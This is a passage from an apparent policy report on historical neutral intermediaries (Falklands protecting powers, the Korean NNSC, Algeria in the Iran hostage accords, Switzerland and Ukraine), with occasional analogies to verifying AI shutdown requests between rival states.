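Wylie and Crossland do not name their three later cases, but the Falklands is the most doubtful, because the neutrals there seem to have done mostly diplomatic work. The safest count is therefore four appointments, plus one that depends on the definition. All five wars were short and fought between two sides that recognised each other as states, and the system has no comparable record in a long war.

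The articles on protecting powers are still in force despite their disuse, so two warring states could still appoint protecting powers. In slides on the ICRC's updated commentaries, Kolanowski (2018) cites protecting powers as an example of state practice departing from a treaty's wording. He also lists the Conventions' conciliation procedure among those that states have not followed, but adds that it has not lapsed.

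### The Falklands

Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to retake the islands. The two countries broke off diplomatic relations but never declared war. Switzerland represented British interests in Argentina, and Brazil passed messages to Britain for Argentina.

Some of these messages concerned hospital ships. Under the Second Convention, a belligerent must give the enemy a hospital ship's name and description, including the number of masts and funnels, ten days before using it. Junod (1990) gives the dates of these notifications in *La protección de las víctimas del conflicto armado de las Islas Falkland-Malvinas*, a study for the ICRC. Britain notified Argentina through the Swiss government on 13 April that the *Uganda*, a cruise ship for schoolchildren, was now a hospital ship. Argentina notified Britain of two hospital ships of its own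 through Brazil on 7 May.

The form of these notices is a fair model for a shutdown request. Each one contained the name of a particular object, a description close enough for the enemy to recognise it, and a specific request, in this case not to fire on it. The neutral did not have to vouch for the contents.

Each side still had reason to wonder whether the other's ships were carrying more than the wounded. The Convention allows neutral observers on board, and the ICRC sent an expert to inspect both fleets' hospital ships at the request of both governments. This is a rare case of warring states inviting the same outsider to check their equipment. It probably helped that the ships were few and easy to find, and that each government revealed little by letting an inspector see its medical facilities.

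Such openness can make a hospital ship's work harder. The ship may not use secret codes for its radio messages, in case it passes on military information. In practice this kept it from talking to its own fleet, since uncoded messages would have given away the warships' positions. Junod points out that the crew therefore could not be told in advance that wounded men were coming.

At Britain's suggestion, Britain and Argentina also set aside a patch of sea north of the islands, about twenty nautical miles across, where hospital ships could wait and exchange wounded. The ICRC's *Argentina/United Kingdom, The Red Cross Box* notes that the Convention does not provide for such a zone and that the two sides set it up without a written agreement.

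A second zone, on land, took longer to arrange. Both governments had accepted the ICRC's offer of services by 4 May, according to the ICRC's *Conflit aux Îles Malouines et Conventions de Genève* (1982). But ICRC delegates could not reach the islands' capital until 10 June, because the airport runway was unusable and they could not get there by boat. They then negotiated a neutral area around the cathedral to shelter civilians. The two sides agreed to it in writing, which the ICRC describes as rare. The fighting ended on 14 June, before anyone had used the zone.

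The ICRC also did most of what the Third Convention assigns to a protecting power. It visited prisoners and registered their names, and it took part in five of the six operations that returned 10,489 soldiers after the fighting. Five Argentine prisoners died in two incidents in British custody, and another was wounded in a third. Britain held inquiries and sent the reports to Argentina through the ICRC, although under Article 121 they should go to the protecting power. This suggests that neither government regarded Brazil or Switzerland as a full protecting power under the Geneva Conventions. Three years later, a minister told Parliament that the Swiss were acting as "protecting power" in Argentina, but the only service he mentioned was consular (Hansard, 1985).

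Even the end of the war was informal. Argentina had not announced a definitive end to hostilities when Britain returned the last prisoners in July. The British government told Parliament it was relying on "a number of indications" that Argentina accepted active hostilities were over (Hansard, 1982).

The Falklands War was an unusually favourable case. Regular forces fought over remote islands for a few weeks, three civilians died, and both governments wanted to be seen following the Conventions strictly.

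### Why governments stopped appointing them

Some governments avoid the obligation by denying that they are at war, as the UN coalition did in Korea. This has little legal basis, because the Conventions apply to any armed conflict between states, even if one party does not recognise it as a war. Britain and Argentina applied them without declaring war. Denial looks like an excuse for governments that already have another reason to keep inspectors out.

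Fear of appearing to recognise the enemy is a better explanation, and it clearly influenced western governments in Korea. It also fits the list of appointments, since neither side in any of those five wars denied the existence of the other's government. A clause in Protocol I of 1977 was meant to remove the problem by stating that appointing or accepting a protecting power does not affect the legal status of the parties, but appointments did not revive. Either governments doubt that the public would notice such a clause, or recognition was never the main obstacle.

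A shortage of acceptable neutrals has blocked some appointments. Moscow rejected Switzerland during the Second World War and again in 2022, when Ukraine wanted Switzerland to represent it. In the Korean War, the only embassies the coalition could find in Pyongyang belonged to Soviet allies. But Britain and Argentina each found a willing neutral within weeks, and a shortage cannot explain the wars in which nobody looked for a neutral.

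There is little evidence that states stopped appointing protecting powers because of the cost. Visiting thousands of prisoners takes many trained diplomats, which might well deter a small neutral state, and the Practical Guide blames neutrals for refusing the role. But in Korea the belligerents did not nominate anyone at the start of the war, so no neutral had the chance to decline because of the expense.

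The ICRC's availability probably did more than cost to end the protecting-power system. Belligerents could point to its delegates as proof that somebody was visiting the camps, while avoiding a foreign government with the Conventions' full authority. The ICRC made this easier during the Korean War by declaring that its task was to bring help and not to pass judgement, a position that western governments welcomed. But it did not want to replace protecting powers, and argued for them throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Frédéric Siordet, a senior member, warned in 1954 that if they could not do their work in good faith, "the entire application of the conventions is compromised".

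Wylie and Crossland's account suggests a simpler motive behind several of these explanations: governments did not want a neutral state examining their conduct. If that is right, warring states would more readily accept a neutral relay that only carried messages than one that could also inspect their data centres.

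## The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea since 1953

Both sides in the Korean War kept neutral inspectors at a distance during the fighting, but each agreed to admit some in order to end the war. The armistice of 27 July 1953 created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, in which Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers were to check that neither side used the ceasefire to build up its forces. The inspections lasted less than three years, but the commission still exists, and Swedish and Swiss officers work from its camp at Panmunjom, on the line between the two Koreas.

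### What the commission had to check

Paragraph 13(c) of the armistice (*Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand*, "The World and Japan" Database, 1953) barred each side from bringing extra soldiers into Korea but let it replace those already there man for man, up to 35,000 a month. Paragraph 13(d) barred extra combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. Each side could replace what it had used up or worn out, piece for piece, with items of the same type and effectiveness, and had to report every shipment.

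Because these rules restricted additions and not totals, the inspectors only had to watch what came in and went out, not count whole armies. Soldiers and weapons could enter through ten places, five on each side, with a team of inspectors at each. Ten mobile teams waited near Panmunjom to investigate reported violations elsewhere.

The UN Command, the American-led force defending South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission. The North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both were Soviet allies, but they qualified because the armistice defined a neutral nation as any whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Each inspection team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. The commission could act only when equal numbers from each pair were present.

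The Supervisory Commission could not enforce anything. It reported to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. The neutrals had to forward a team's report at once, untranslated, but the two armies could not take final action on it until the neutrals had evaluated it. An officer who disagreed with the rest of the team could write a separate report, which counted as "informational only".

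The armistice also barred the teams from examining the secret design of any weapon. An inspector looking for a rogue AI in an enemy's data centre would probably have to accept a similar limit, but it would be harder to comply with, because the evidence might be inside the software the enemy wanted to protect.

### Apples at Sinuiju

Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, draws on the memoirs and reports of Swedish and Swiss officers to describe how little the teams saw in the North. The North Koreans wanted two hours' notice of any check and would not show original documents. At Manpo the inspectors looked at about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North's figures exactly. Sinanju had no traffic at all. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, who headed the Swedish delegation, toured a railway station at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, in a party of about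 thirty. He found many boxes of apples there, and there was scrap metal at a second station.

James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, writes that there was strong evidence that the North was bringing in aircraft and weapons by other routes. Grafström thought effective control would require about a hundred inspection sites on each side.

The teams in the South had more to inspect, because the UN Command was rotating huge numbers of troops and reported them. But its paperwork was so careless that the Swedes and Swiss had trouble evaluating the figures. From April 1954 it also stopped showing original documents and required the teams to apply before inspecting troop rotations, and by then the commission knew only what the two armies chose to tell it.

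### Split votes and spying charges

In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit the airfield at Uiju because it had intelligence that the North had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a shipment could be possible and refused to send anyone, then complained about a formal mistake in the request. When a team finally went, it searched the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no crates.

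That left the question of when the fighters on the base had arrived. The Swiss member asked to see the aviation log, and the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks suggested a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission sent no report.

The commission's divided membership caused the delay and the missing report, but not the refusal to produce the log. Without the log, even four honest and united neutrals would have departed from Uiju not knowing when the aircraft had arrived.

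The Americans also believed that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were spying in the South. This is easy to believe, since the armistice gave officers from two Soviet allies a reason to count American weapons in Inchon and Pusan. According to Jonsson, Poland and Czechoslovakia each had a delegation of 300 people, compared with 96 Swiss and 75 Swedes, because they wanted to run their own supplies and communications. Around New Year 1955, South Korea's police chief advised both delegations to leave "peacefully", as nobody could guarantee their safety.

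The United States had pressed hard for the commission during the armistice talks. It came to regard the commission as "worse than useless", in the words of the American scholar Fred Iklé (quoted by Jonsson), because the inspectors could not stop the North from rearming but did inhibit the American response.

### The end of inspections

The Swedes were among the first to want the commission abolished. Paul Mohn, a Swedish general who served on it, argued for this in April 1954. But neither Sweden nor Switzerland would withdraw at American request, because they feared damaging relations with China and the Soviet Union. Instead, the commission proposed in a letter of May 1955 to keep only three ports of entry on each side and to staff the teams from two nations rather than four (summarised in Dodis 1955). A year later three teams remained on each side, according to the newspaper report *Korean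 Truce Supervision* (Papers Past).

On 25 May 1956 the sixteen governments that had sent troops to the UN Command agreed to remove the inspectors from the South. According to the US State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* (1956), Britain was to deliver a note in Beijing, and the UN Command would then announce the suspension at Panmunjom. Washington planned to tell the Swiss and Swedes, the two neutrals the UN Command had chosen, at the same time as Britain delivered its note to the Chinese.

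The UN Command announced the suspension on 31 May. Its senior member, General Robert Gard, complained that the North had submitted 162 reports on combat material while the Command had submitted 1,969, and that none of the North's reports mentioned aircraft. He did not mention the restrictions in the South. When the suspension took effect on 9 June, the commission's secretariat had four hours to act on it, and passed the order to its teams over the only telephone line in the Swiss camp. The commission also withdrew its teams from the North.

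In a report to the United Nations that August, the Americans called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. Jonsson objects that the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. The contract argument also required proof that the North had broken its side, which inspectors who had seen only apples and scrap could not provide. When American officials discussed dropping the limit on weapons, they readily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile, but found the North's violations hard to prove.

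In November 1956 the North in turn asked for an inspection, after an incident involving an F-51 aircraft. The Swiss and Swedish members rejected the request, as the US State Department's *CINCUNC Views on NNSC and Paragraph 13(d) of the Korean Armistice Agreement* records.

The weapons limit lasted another year. On 21 June 1957 General Homer Litzenberg told the North Koreans and Chinese that the UN Command would not consider itself bound by paragraph 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the northern side had shown by its actions that it would comply. According to a US State Department note on the meeting, the northern delegate replied that the Americans wanted to turn South Korea into a "base of atomic warfare". He had some grounds for saying so, since Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said in May that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea, and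 the UN Command's commander had proposed dropping both limits as early as January 1955. The North's obstruction was real, but even competent inspectors would have hindered those plans.

### Why both sides kept it

Once the commission could no longer obstruct rearmament, the South stopped trying to get rid of it. In July 1957 South Korea's chief of staff told the Swedish delegate that he appreciated Sweden's contribution. A Swedish colonel, Tore Wigforss, thought this was partly because the Swedes and Swiss had just blocked a Polish and Czechoslovak attempt to condemn the UN Command for dropping the weapons limit. The South also feared that the North would win a propaganda victory if the commission closed. The North had always wanted to keep the commission, and used it to address world opinion.

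Some northern officers said privately that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. Jonsson concludes that its mere presence helped to keep the peace. But much of the evidence comes from Swedish officers' reports to their own foreign ministry, and it is hard to separate the effect of a few dozen neutral officers from that of the American troops in the South. It is safer to claim only that keeping the commission was an easy way for each side to show that it still recognised the armistice.

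### North Korea expels its own neutrals

When communist rule ended in Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1989, North Korea lost its allies on the commission. Jonsson (2009), in *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula*, describes how it removed both delegations. Czechoslovakia split into two states on 1 January 1993, and North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, although the UN Command and even China did. North Korea suggested Finland or Cuba instead but never nominated anyone. Later in January it interrupted the Czech delegation's food, water and electricity, and the Czechs left in April.

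The Poles stayed longer, until North Korea told them in January 1995 to leave by the end of February. They protested by not shaving and by wearing civilian clothes, but had to leave on 28 February. In May North Korea barred the remaining members from crossing the line without special permission.

Poland never gave up its seat, even after North Korea expelled its delegation. The commission could not hold a valid meeting without someone from the northern pair, a rule that had once given the North a veto. Polish officers therefore travelled to Panmunjom through South Korea thirteen times between 1995 and early 1999 to sign the commission's papers.

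### What the officers do today

Sweden and Switzerland each keep five officers in Korea, and two Polish officers visit about twice a year, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*. Most of the work is tasks the commission took on from 2005 after talks with the UN Command. The officers inspect military units in and near the demilitarised zone, watch large exercises, investigate incidents, and teach South Korean soldiers about the armistice. They have no contact with the North.

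Jonsson gives examples of the commission's work in the 2000s. In March 2006 its members observed an American and South Korean exercise involving more than 100,000 troops, to verify that it was defensive. They have also interviewed North Korean soldiers who crossed the line, to find out whether they wanted to stay in the South. In January 2007 the commission reviewed six months of UN Command reports on troops and material and found no violations, but it had received no reports from the North.

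This work gives outsiders some assurance about the South's conduct, but North Korea does not accept it. In a 2008 letter to the UN Security Council, the North called the commission defunct and accused the United States of preparing the Swiss and Swedes to act as "eyewitnesses" in its favour. Two of the three members are now American allies, since Poland joined NATO in 1999 and Sweden in 2024, although both still meet the armistice's definition of a neutral nation.

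The three governments consult every year, and met in Stockholm in April 2025 and in Warsaw in April 2026. The *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, issued after the Warsaw meeting, described the commission as building confidence on both sides of the line. That description is hard to reconcile with the commission's lack of contact with the North.

In autumn 2026, Switzerland tried to open a separate channel to Pyongyang through what would be its first dedicated political office there (Reddy, 2026, *Swiss delegation visits North Korea to prepare launch of first diplomatic office*). South Korea hoped to use the office to restore contact with the North (Skai.gr, 2026, *Ελβετία*). The channel lasted only weeks. Switzerland had imposed sanctions on a North Korean children's camp over the transfer of children from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine (Reuters,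 2026, *North Korea to consider shutting down Swiss diplomatic office in Pyongyang*). On 25 November, North Korea announced that it was expelling the head of the office and called the sanctions an "open hostile act" (Choi, 2026, *North Korea expels Swiss diplomat over sanctions on children's camp*).

### One neutral each, or one for both

The commission's four members were neutral in that they had not fought in the war, but two belonged to each side. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, describes Switzerland and Sweden as neutral representatives of the South. The great advantage of this arrangement in 1953 was that both sides would sign it. They might never have found four countries they both trusted, since the Soviet Union had refused to regard Switzerland as neutral during the Second World War and the Americans saw Poland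 and Czechoslovakia as Soviet satellites.

Pairing also protects each belligerent from a false accusation, because the commission cannot find against it unless its own nominees agree. Those nominees can also block a true accusation. A finding they accepted would be very hard to deny, but at Uiju the commission could not agree on any finding.

Lee thinks the Supervisory Commission lacked a referee. The same armistice provided one for a separate commission on prisoners who refused to go home, by adding India as a fifth member. But a referee has to be acceptable to both sides, and pairing is meant for cases where nobody is acceptable to both. Where such a neutral exists, the arrangement can be much simpler. In the Falklands War, for example, one ICRC expert inspected both fleets' hospital ships.

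The commission's history suggests that pairing neutrals, one chosen by each side, would work better for carrying messages than for checking them. If A gave the same detection claim to both neutrals, B would receive it from a government it trusted, and the two neutrals would not have to agree. For checking, each neutral could report separately, so that B at least learned what its own nominee had seen. The Korean rules discouraged this by treating individual reports as mere information.

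However, better rules on membership would not have given the inspectors better access. Even a commission that both sides trusted would have had five fixed posts in the North, and the North Koreans would have expected two hours' notice at each one.

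## Algeria as messenger and guarantor between Iran and the United States, 1980–1981

The neutral inspectors in Korea could report what they saw, but neither army had to act on their reports. Algeria had more power in January 1981. Once it certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, the Algerian central bank could release billions of dollars that the United States had placed in an account in London.

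The crisis began on 4 November 1979, when Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran after President Jimmy Carter let Iran's deposed Shah into the United States for medical treatment. Ten days later Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States and in American banks abroad. In April 1980 he broke off relations, leaving Switzerland to represent American interests in Tehran, and sent a rescue mission that failed in the desert, killing eight Americans. Algeria was not strictly an intermediary between belligerents, because Iran and the United States were not at war, but the two governments had no direct contact and neither would act first on the other's promise.

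### Why Iran chose Algeria

Earlier go-betweens failed mainly because Iran did not want a deal. UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim tried in January 1980, and a UN commission tried in March. In April Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, announced that a parliament not yet in session would decide what happened to the hostages. By autumn, the Shah was dead and Iran was at war with Iraq and short of cash. On 12 September Khomeini listed four conditions for releasing the hostages: the return of the Shah's wealth, the cancellation of American claims against Iran, the unfreezing of Iran's assets, and an American promise not to interfere in Iran's affairs. Parliament adopted them on 2 November. The next day, Algeria told Washington that Iran was ready to negotiate through the Algerian government.

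Algeria suited both sides. It had diplomatic relations with each and had stayed neutral in the Iran-Iraq war. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages*, published on the day of the release, says that Algeria's long war of independence against France gave it stature in revolutionary Iran, while its oil sales tied it to the West. Algerian negotiators made it known that they had no sympathy for Iran's largest financial demand, but they did not publicly condemn Iran.

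Algeria's role also helped protect Iranian politicians from criticism at home. None of Iran's rival factions wanted a reputation for compromising with the United States, and Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* reported that officials in Tehran presented the latest American proposals as "Algerian" ones. Swiss diplomats could have carried the same papers, but Switzerland represented the United States in Tehran, so proposals from it would probably have been harder to present as independent.

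### Carrying each side's legal limits to the other

Foreign Minister Mohamed Seddik Benyahia led the Algerian team, whose other main members were Redha Malek, the ambassador in Washington; Abdelkrim Gheraib, the ambassador in Tehran; and Seghir Mostefai, the head of Algeria's central bank. They began work on 10 November, when US Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher brought the American response to Algiers, and then shuttled between the capitals, meeting Americans and Iranians separately. The journalist Elizabeth Colton twice boarded the same Concorde as the two ambassadors to get them talking. In the Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis*, she recalls that they described themselves as messengers and "unbiased interpreters".

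Khomeini's conditions included things that Carter could not deliver. In ADST's oral history *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022), Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who drafted much of the settlement, explains that the United States could neither waive all American claims nor return the Shah's wealth. In December Iran accepted arbitration of the claims but also demanded a deposit of $24 billion, including $10 billion for the Shah's fortune. An Algerian delegation went to Washington over Christmas for consultations, then took the American answer to Tehran.

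In the final agreement, the United States did not hand over any of the Shah's money. It promised to freeze the property of any close relative whom Iran sued in an American court, require people who knew about such property to report it, and tell the courts that sovereign immunity did not bar Iran's claims, but Iran would still have to win its cases. Iranian officials could present these promises as progress on their first condition, and Carter did not have to commit to anything that only a judge could grant.

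The Algerians also told the Americans what Tehran would accept. Feldman and a colleague had prepared a 25-page agreement on arbitration, which Christopher thought was too long to give the Algerians. Feldman's team cut it to about eight pages, but the Algerians doubted that the Iranians could handle even that much legal language. The final text was three and a half pages long.

The Algerians also passed on Iran's objections to claims from American companies that foreigners controlled and to claims under contracts that reserved disputes for Iranian courts. The first objection was easy to resolve, but the second, Feldman recalls, "bedeviled us to the end". Iran's government submitted the agreed text to parliament at the last moment, and parliament insisted on excluding those contracts. The Americans did not know how many such contracts there were, but gave way because Carter had only days left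 in office.

Using Algeria as an intermediary did not keep the negotiations secret. *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a Congressional Research Service chronology, reports that Iranian newspapers printed the confidential American proposals on 28 December. Its researchers compiled the chronology from public reports they had not verified.

### A declaration that each side could accept alone

Iran would not sign an agreement with the United States. Chikhaoui (2021), in *40 Years Later*, credits the Algerians with the idea that Algeria should issue a declaration of each government's commitments. Each government then accepted the declaration separately. This let Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, insist on 19 January 1981 that Iran was making an agreement with Algeria and not with Washington. Algeria had moved from good offices into mediation by proposing a form for the settlement.

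The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) describes the obligations as "interdependent", although Chikhaoui calls them "independent". The difference is important because neither government had to complete its part unless the other performed, even though they signed separately. This declaration, a second one on claims and a set of supporting undertakings make up the Algiers Accords.

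### The exchange, step by step

The accords set out the following order:

1. The United States moves Iranian gold, cash and securities into an escrow account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. (An escrow account holds assets until an agreed condition is met.)
2. When the account holds $7.955 billion, the Bank of England notifies the Algerian central bank, which notifies the governments of Algeria, Iran and the United States.
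3. Iran immediately lets the 52 hostages leave.
4. The Algerian government certifies to its central bank that they have safely departed from Iran.
5. The Algerian central bank instructs the Bank of England to distribute the money.

On 19 January Carter and Nabavi described this sequence in opposite ways. In *Remarks Announcing United States-Iran Agreement for Release of the Hostages*, Carter (1981) told reporters that the United States would transfer the assets after the hostages were free. Nabavi told Iranians that the hostages would go free after the assets had been deposited. Both accounts were correct because escrow splits a payment into two steps. The United States gave up control of the money before the release and Iran gained control of it afterwards, so each government could tell its public that the other had moved first.

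The accords also allowed either side to withdraw on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. If the United States gave notice and the hostages still got out within the 72 hours, Iran's money would be released as planned, so Washington could not get the hostages back and keep the money by withdrawing at the last moment. If that period ended without a certificate, or if Iran was the one to withdraw, the money would return to the United States.

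London was a surprising place for Iran to accept, because Iran's central bank had sued there in December 1979 to unblock its deposits, which stayed frozen throughout the crisis. Iran probably tolerated the choice because the account was in Algeria's name and the Bank of England could act only on Algerian instructions. Algeria decided when the money would move but did not hold it.

The gold was easy to transfer. According to Time, officials in Manhattan labelled about 4,000 gold bars as belonging to the Bank of England, which relabelled the same amount of its own gold in London as American, so no gold had to cross the Atlantic. The deposits were harder, because dozens of private banks had to send instructions to London overnight.

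### Twenty-six hours of delay

Carter announced at about 5 a.m. Washington time on 19 January that both sides had signed. Algeria did not confirm until 7 a.m. the next day that all the money was in place.

The first problem appeared within hours, when journalists in London reported that the Bank of England had no valid approval of the escrow arrangement from Iran's central bank. The document was either missing or unsigned, depending on the account. It was also unclear whether the Iranian official in London had the authority to sign it.

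That afternoon, Nabavi denounced an eleven-page appendix, which he said American bankers had added at the last minute to make Iran drop its claims to any assets beyond the $8 billion. The American side replied that Iran's own representatives in London had helped to write it. The Congressional Research Service's chronology includes reports that Algerian diplomats in Tehran persuaded the Iranians that the appendix was neither new nor harmful. So Algeria, the guarantor, still had to act as a messenger after the signing, which an escrow bank with nobody in Tehran could not have done.

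During the night, some of the codes that authenticated the banks' telexed payment orders did not come through properly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and others hesitated to move billions of dollars without proper documentation. At around two in the morning, Feldman telephoned the State Department's operations centre and overheard Carter telling the New York Fed's lawyer to take a nap while the president dealt with the problem. Feldman later read that Treasury Secretary William Miller had made the necessary calls. These calls could replace the codes because the bankers knew and trusted the people calling them, a remedy two hostile governments would not have had.

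News reports were unreliable throughout. On the morning of 19 January, Radio Monte Carlo announced that the hostages were free and waiting at the airport. Four hours later, Agence France-Presse reported that they were about to land in Turkey, but withdrew the report within half an hour. The hostages did not leave Tehran until the next day.

Algeria's own evidence was much better, because six Algerian doctors had examined the hostages, Gheraib was at the airport to see them leave, and the planes and crews were Algerian. Iran had asked for the doctors, reportedly so it could use their findings to rebut later accusations of mistreatment. Both sides therefore had a reason to want an Algerian record of the hostages' condition.

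The plane took off at about 12:25 p.m. Washington time on 20 January, shortly after Ronald Reagan had replaced Carter as president. The accords required Iran to release the hostages as soon as the money was in place, but Iran had waited more than five hours, apparently to deny Carter the credit. Iran faced no penalty for the delay because the accords did not include one. American negotiators could have withdrawn only by giving 72 hours' notice, and they were not going to do that with the hostages about to board.

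### Who got the money

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | $3.667 billion | To repay loans to Iran from groups of banks that included American ones |
| Kept in the escrow account | $1.418 billion | To cover other debts to American banks, and disputed interest |
| Iran | About $2.87 billion | The remainder |
| Total | $7.955 billion | |

Iran thus received just over a third of the money at once. It would have received more under the American proposal that the Algerians delivered on 2 January, which offered up to $5.5 billion on the day of the release and let Iran resume its loan repayments separately. Nabavi said Iran paid off the loans because it wanted no more financial dealings with the United States.

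The escrow account made the exchange safe for both sides, but Iranians disagreed about whether the bargain was a good one. Nabavi's government celebrated a victory, while the newspaper of President Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, a rival of the negotiators, wrote that the United States had "duped" Iran and met none of the four conditions. Feldman considers the settlement a success for Carter, who got the hostages home without paying ransom.

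The repayment of the bank loans soon led to another dispute. In April 1981 an Iranian central bank official complained that American banks had taken at least $400 million more than Iran owed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US bankers cheated Iran, Central Bank official says*. A New York Fed spokesman acknowledged a discrepancy nearly as large. The negotiators had set the sums in a hurry, and Algeria had certified only that the hostages had left, so its certificate did not confirm the figures. The money at the Bank of England took many years to clear. A 1996 settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) still drew on what remained there.

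Algeria also had to worry about whether the new American administration would keep Carter's promises. Reagan's advisers asked State Department lawyers whether he could reject the accords on the grounds that Iran had obtained them under duress. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*, the Algerian government asked Washington to explain remarks about whether the United States would respect the accords. The administration approved them in February, and the US Supreme Court upheld them later that year.

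### The tribunal in The Hague

Hundreds of American companies had sued Iran in American courts over cancelled contracts, unpaid debts and seized property, and had obtained court orders tying up about $2.2 billion of its deposits. Carter's administration had encouraged the lawsuits to put pressure on Iran, but by the end of 1980 Iran wanted them stopped before it released any hostages. The accords moved the claims to a new court, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Feldman and his colleague chose The Hague because they thought Iran would accept it more readily than anywhere else.

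The tribunal has nine members. Iran appoints three, the United States appoints three, and those six choose the other three. Most cases go to a three-member panel, with one member from each group. A decision needs only two votes, so neither government can block it alone the way each side's nominees could on the Korean commission. The rules allow a case to proceed if one government stays away. Awards are final, and the winner can enforce them in the courts of any country.

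The accords set up a security account to make sure that successful American claimants would be paid. As Iranian deposits came out of banks in the United States, half went to Iran and half into this account, until it held $1 billion. Iran had to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account could be used only to secure and pay awards, according to Tractatenblad (1981), the Dutch government's treaty series. It was in the name of Algeria's central bank, and both governments accepted the Dutch central bank in Amsterdam as the place to keep it. Feldman describes such a fund as unprecedented in international claims practice.

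The hostages got nothing from the tribunal because the United States had agreed to bar their claims against Iran, a concession Feldman calls "the price of freedom".

The tribunal has completed more than 3,900 cases, according to Schwebel and Teitelbaum's *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* (2017). Claims by private citizens and companies are finished. The remaining disputes are between the two governments, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Some are about the meaning of the accords, and others are about contracts for goods and services, including military aircraft that the Shah had ordered and the United States never delivered.

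The two governments settled one large dispute in January 2016. The United States sent Iran $400 million in cash on the day that Iran released several American prisoners, and Fortune (2016) noted that the timing was bound to arouse suspicion. The White House maintained that the payment simply settled an old debt. In 1981, a published agreement had linked the money to the release of the hostages, and a third government had supervised both. There was no such agreement in 2016, so outsiders could only guess whether the payment and the release were connected.

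In February 2026 Iran still had claims worth billions of dollars before the tribunal, some dating from 1981. The tribunal heard arguments on the largest claim in 2019, according to *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (2026), Boies Schiller Flexner's summary of an article by one of the law firm's partners. *Case A-34*, by the London barristers of Doughty Street Chambers, discusses another case that Iran has reportedly filed during its conflict with the United States. The two governments can still use the tribunal, though they would be very unlikely to agree to create one now.

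### When a guarantor can work

The Algerian case suggests three conditions under which a guarantor can spare two distrustful parties from having to move first.

The parties need assets that they can divide and hand to someone else. The negotiators could settle several disputes at once by splitting the money into parts for the banks, disputed debts and Iran. It made sense for the money to move first because it could be returned intact if the deal collapsed, whereas Iran could not have recovered the hostages once they had left.

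Arrangements like this also need an event that an outsider can observe and that either happens or does not. The departure of 52 named people from Iran was close to ideal. Algeria could count them, and a false certificate would have come to light within hours, when no Americans got off the plane. It would be much harder to certify that an AI system was being kept switched off.

Finally, both parties must trust the certifier. Algeria had earned some trust by carrying messages for eleven weeks before anyone relied on its certificate, and it would have gained little by lying. Its diplomats also had direct access to the event they were certifying, access that the neutral inspectors in Korea rarely had.

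One of Iran's four conditions, that the United States stay out of its affairs, met none of these requirements. In the accords, the United States pledged that it "is and from now on will be" its policy not to intervene in Iran's affairs, politically or militarily. Iranian radio had demanded the words "from now on" two weeks before the signing. The promise had no end date, so Algeria could never certify that the United States had kept it, and no money in escrow depended on it. If the United States broke the promise, Iran's remedy under the accords was to go to the tribunal in The Hague.

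## Ukraine: Russia's refusal of Switzerland, and the work of the Red Cross and the Emirates

Iran and the United States had both accepted Algeria before it carried its first proposal. Switzerland agreed in August 2022 to represent Ukraine in Russia but could never begin, because Russia no longer considered it neutral. Russia has still dealt with other intermediaries during the war, including the ICRC, which is also Swiss, and the United Arab Emirates.

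The war began with Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 and was still going on in early December 2026. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported that the next round had no date and that Russia had attacked Kyiv every day for a week.

### Moscow turns Switzerland down

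Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations as soon as the invasion began, which left Ukrainians in Russia without consulates. Four days later Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. Ukraine still wanted Switzerland as its protecting power, and the two governments had finished negotiating the mandate by 10 August. According to European Pravda's *Switzerland Agrees to Represent Ukraine in Russia, but Moscow Hostile* (2022), a Swiss foreign ministry spokesman said Russia would have to consent before the mandate took effect.

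Russia refused the next day. Ivan Nechayev, a foreign ministry spokesman, said Switzerland had lost its neutrality by joining the sanctions and could not act "as a mediator or a representative of interests", as quoted in TASS's *Switzerland cannot represent Ukrainian interests after losing neutrality*. The Swiss had also asked about representing Russia in Ukraine, and Nechayev ruled that out too.

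This was a Vienna mandate, the diplomatic kind. Its text is secret, but its main aim was to provide consular services to Ukrainians living in Russia, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*. The mandate alone would not have sent Swiss diplomats into prisoner-of-war camps. Russia had the right to refuse it without giving a reason.

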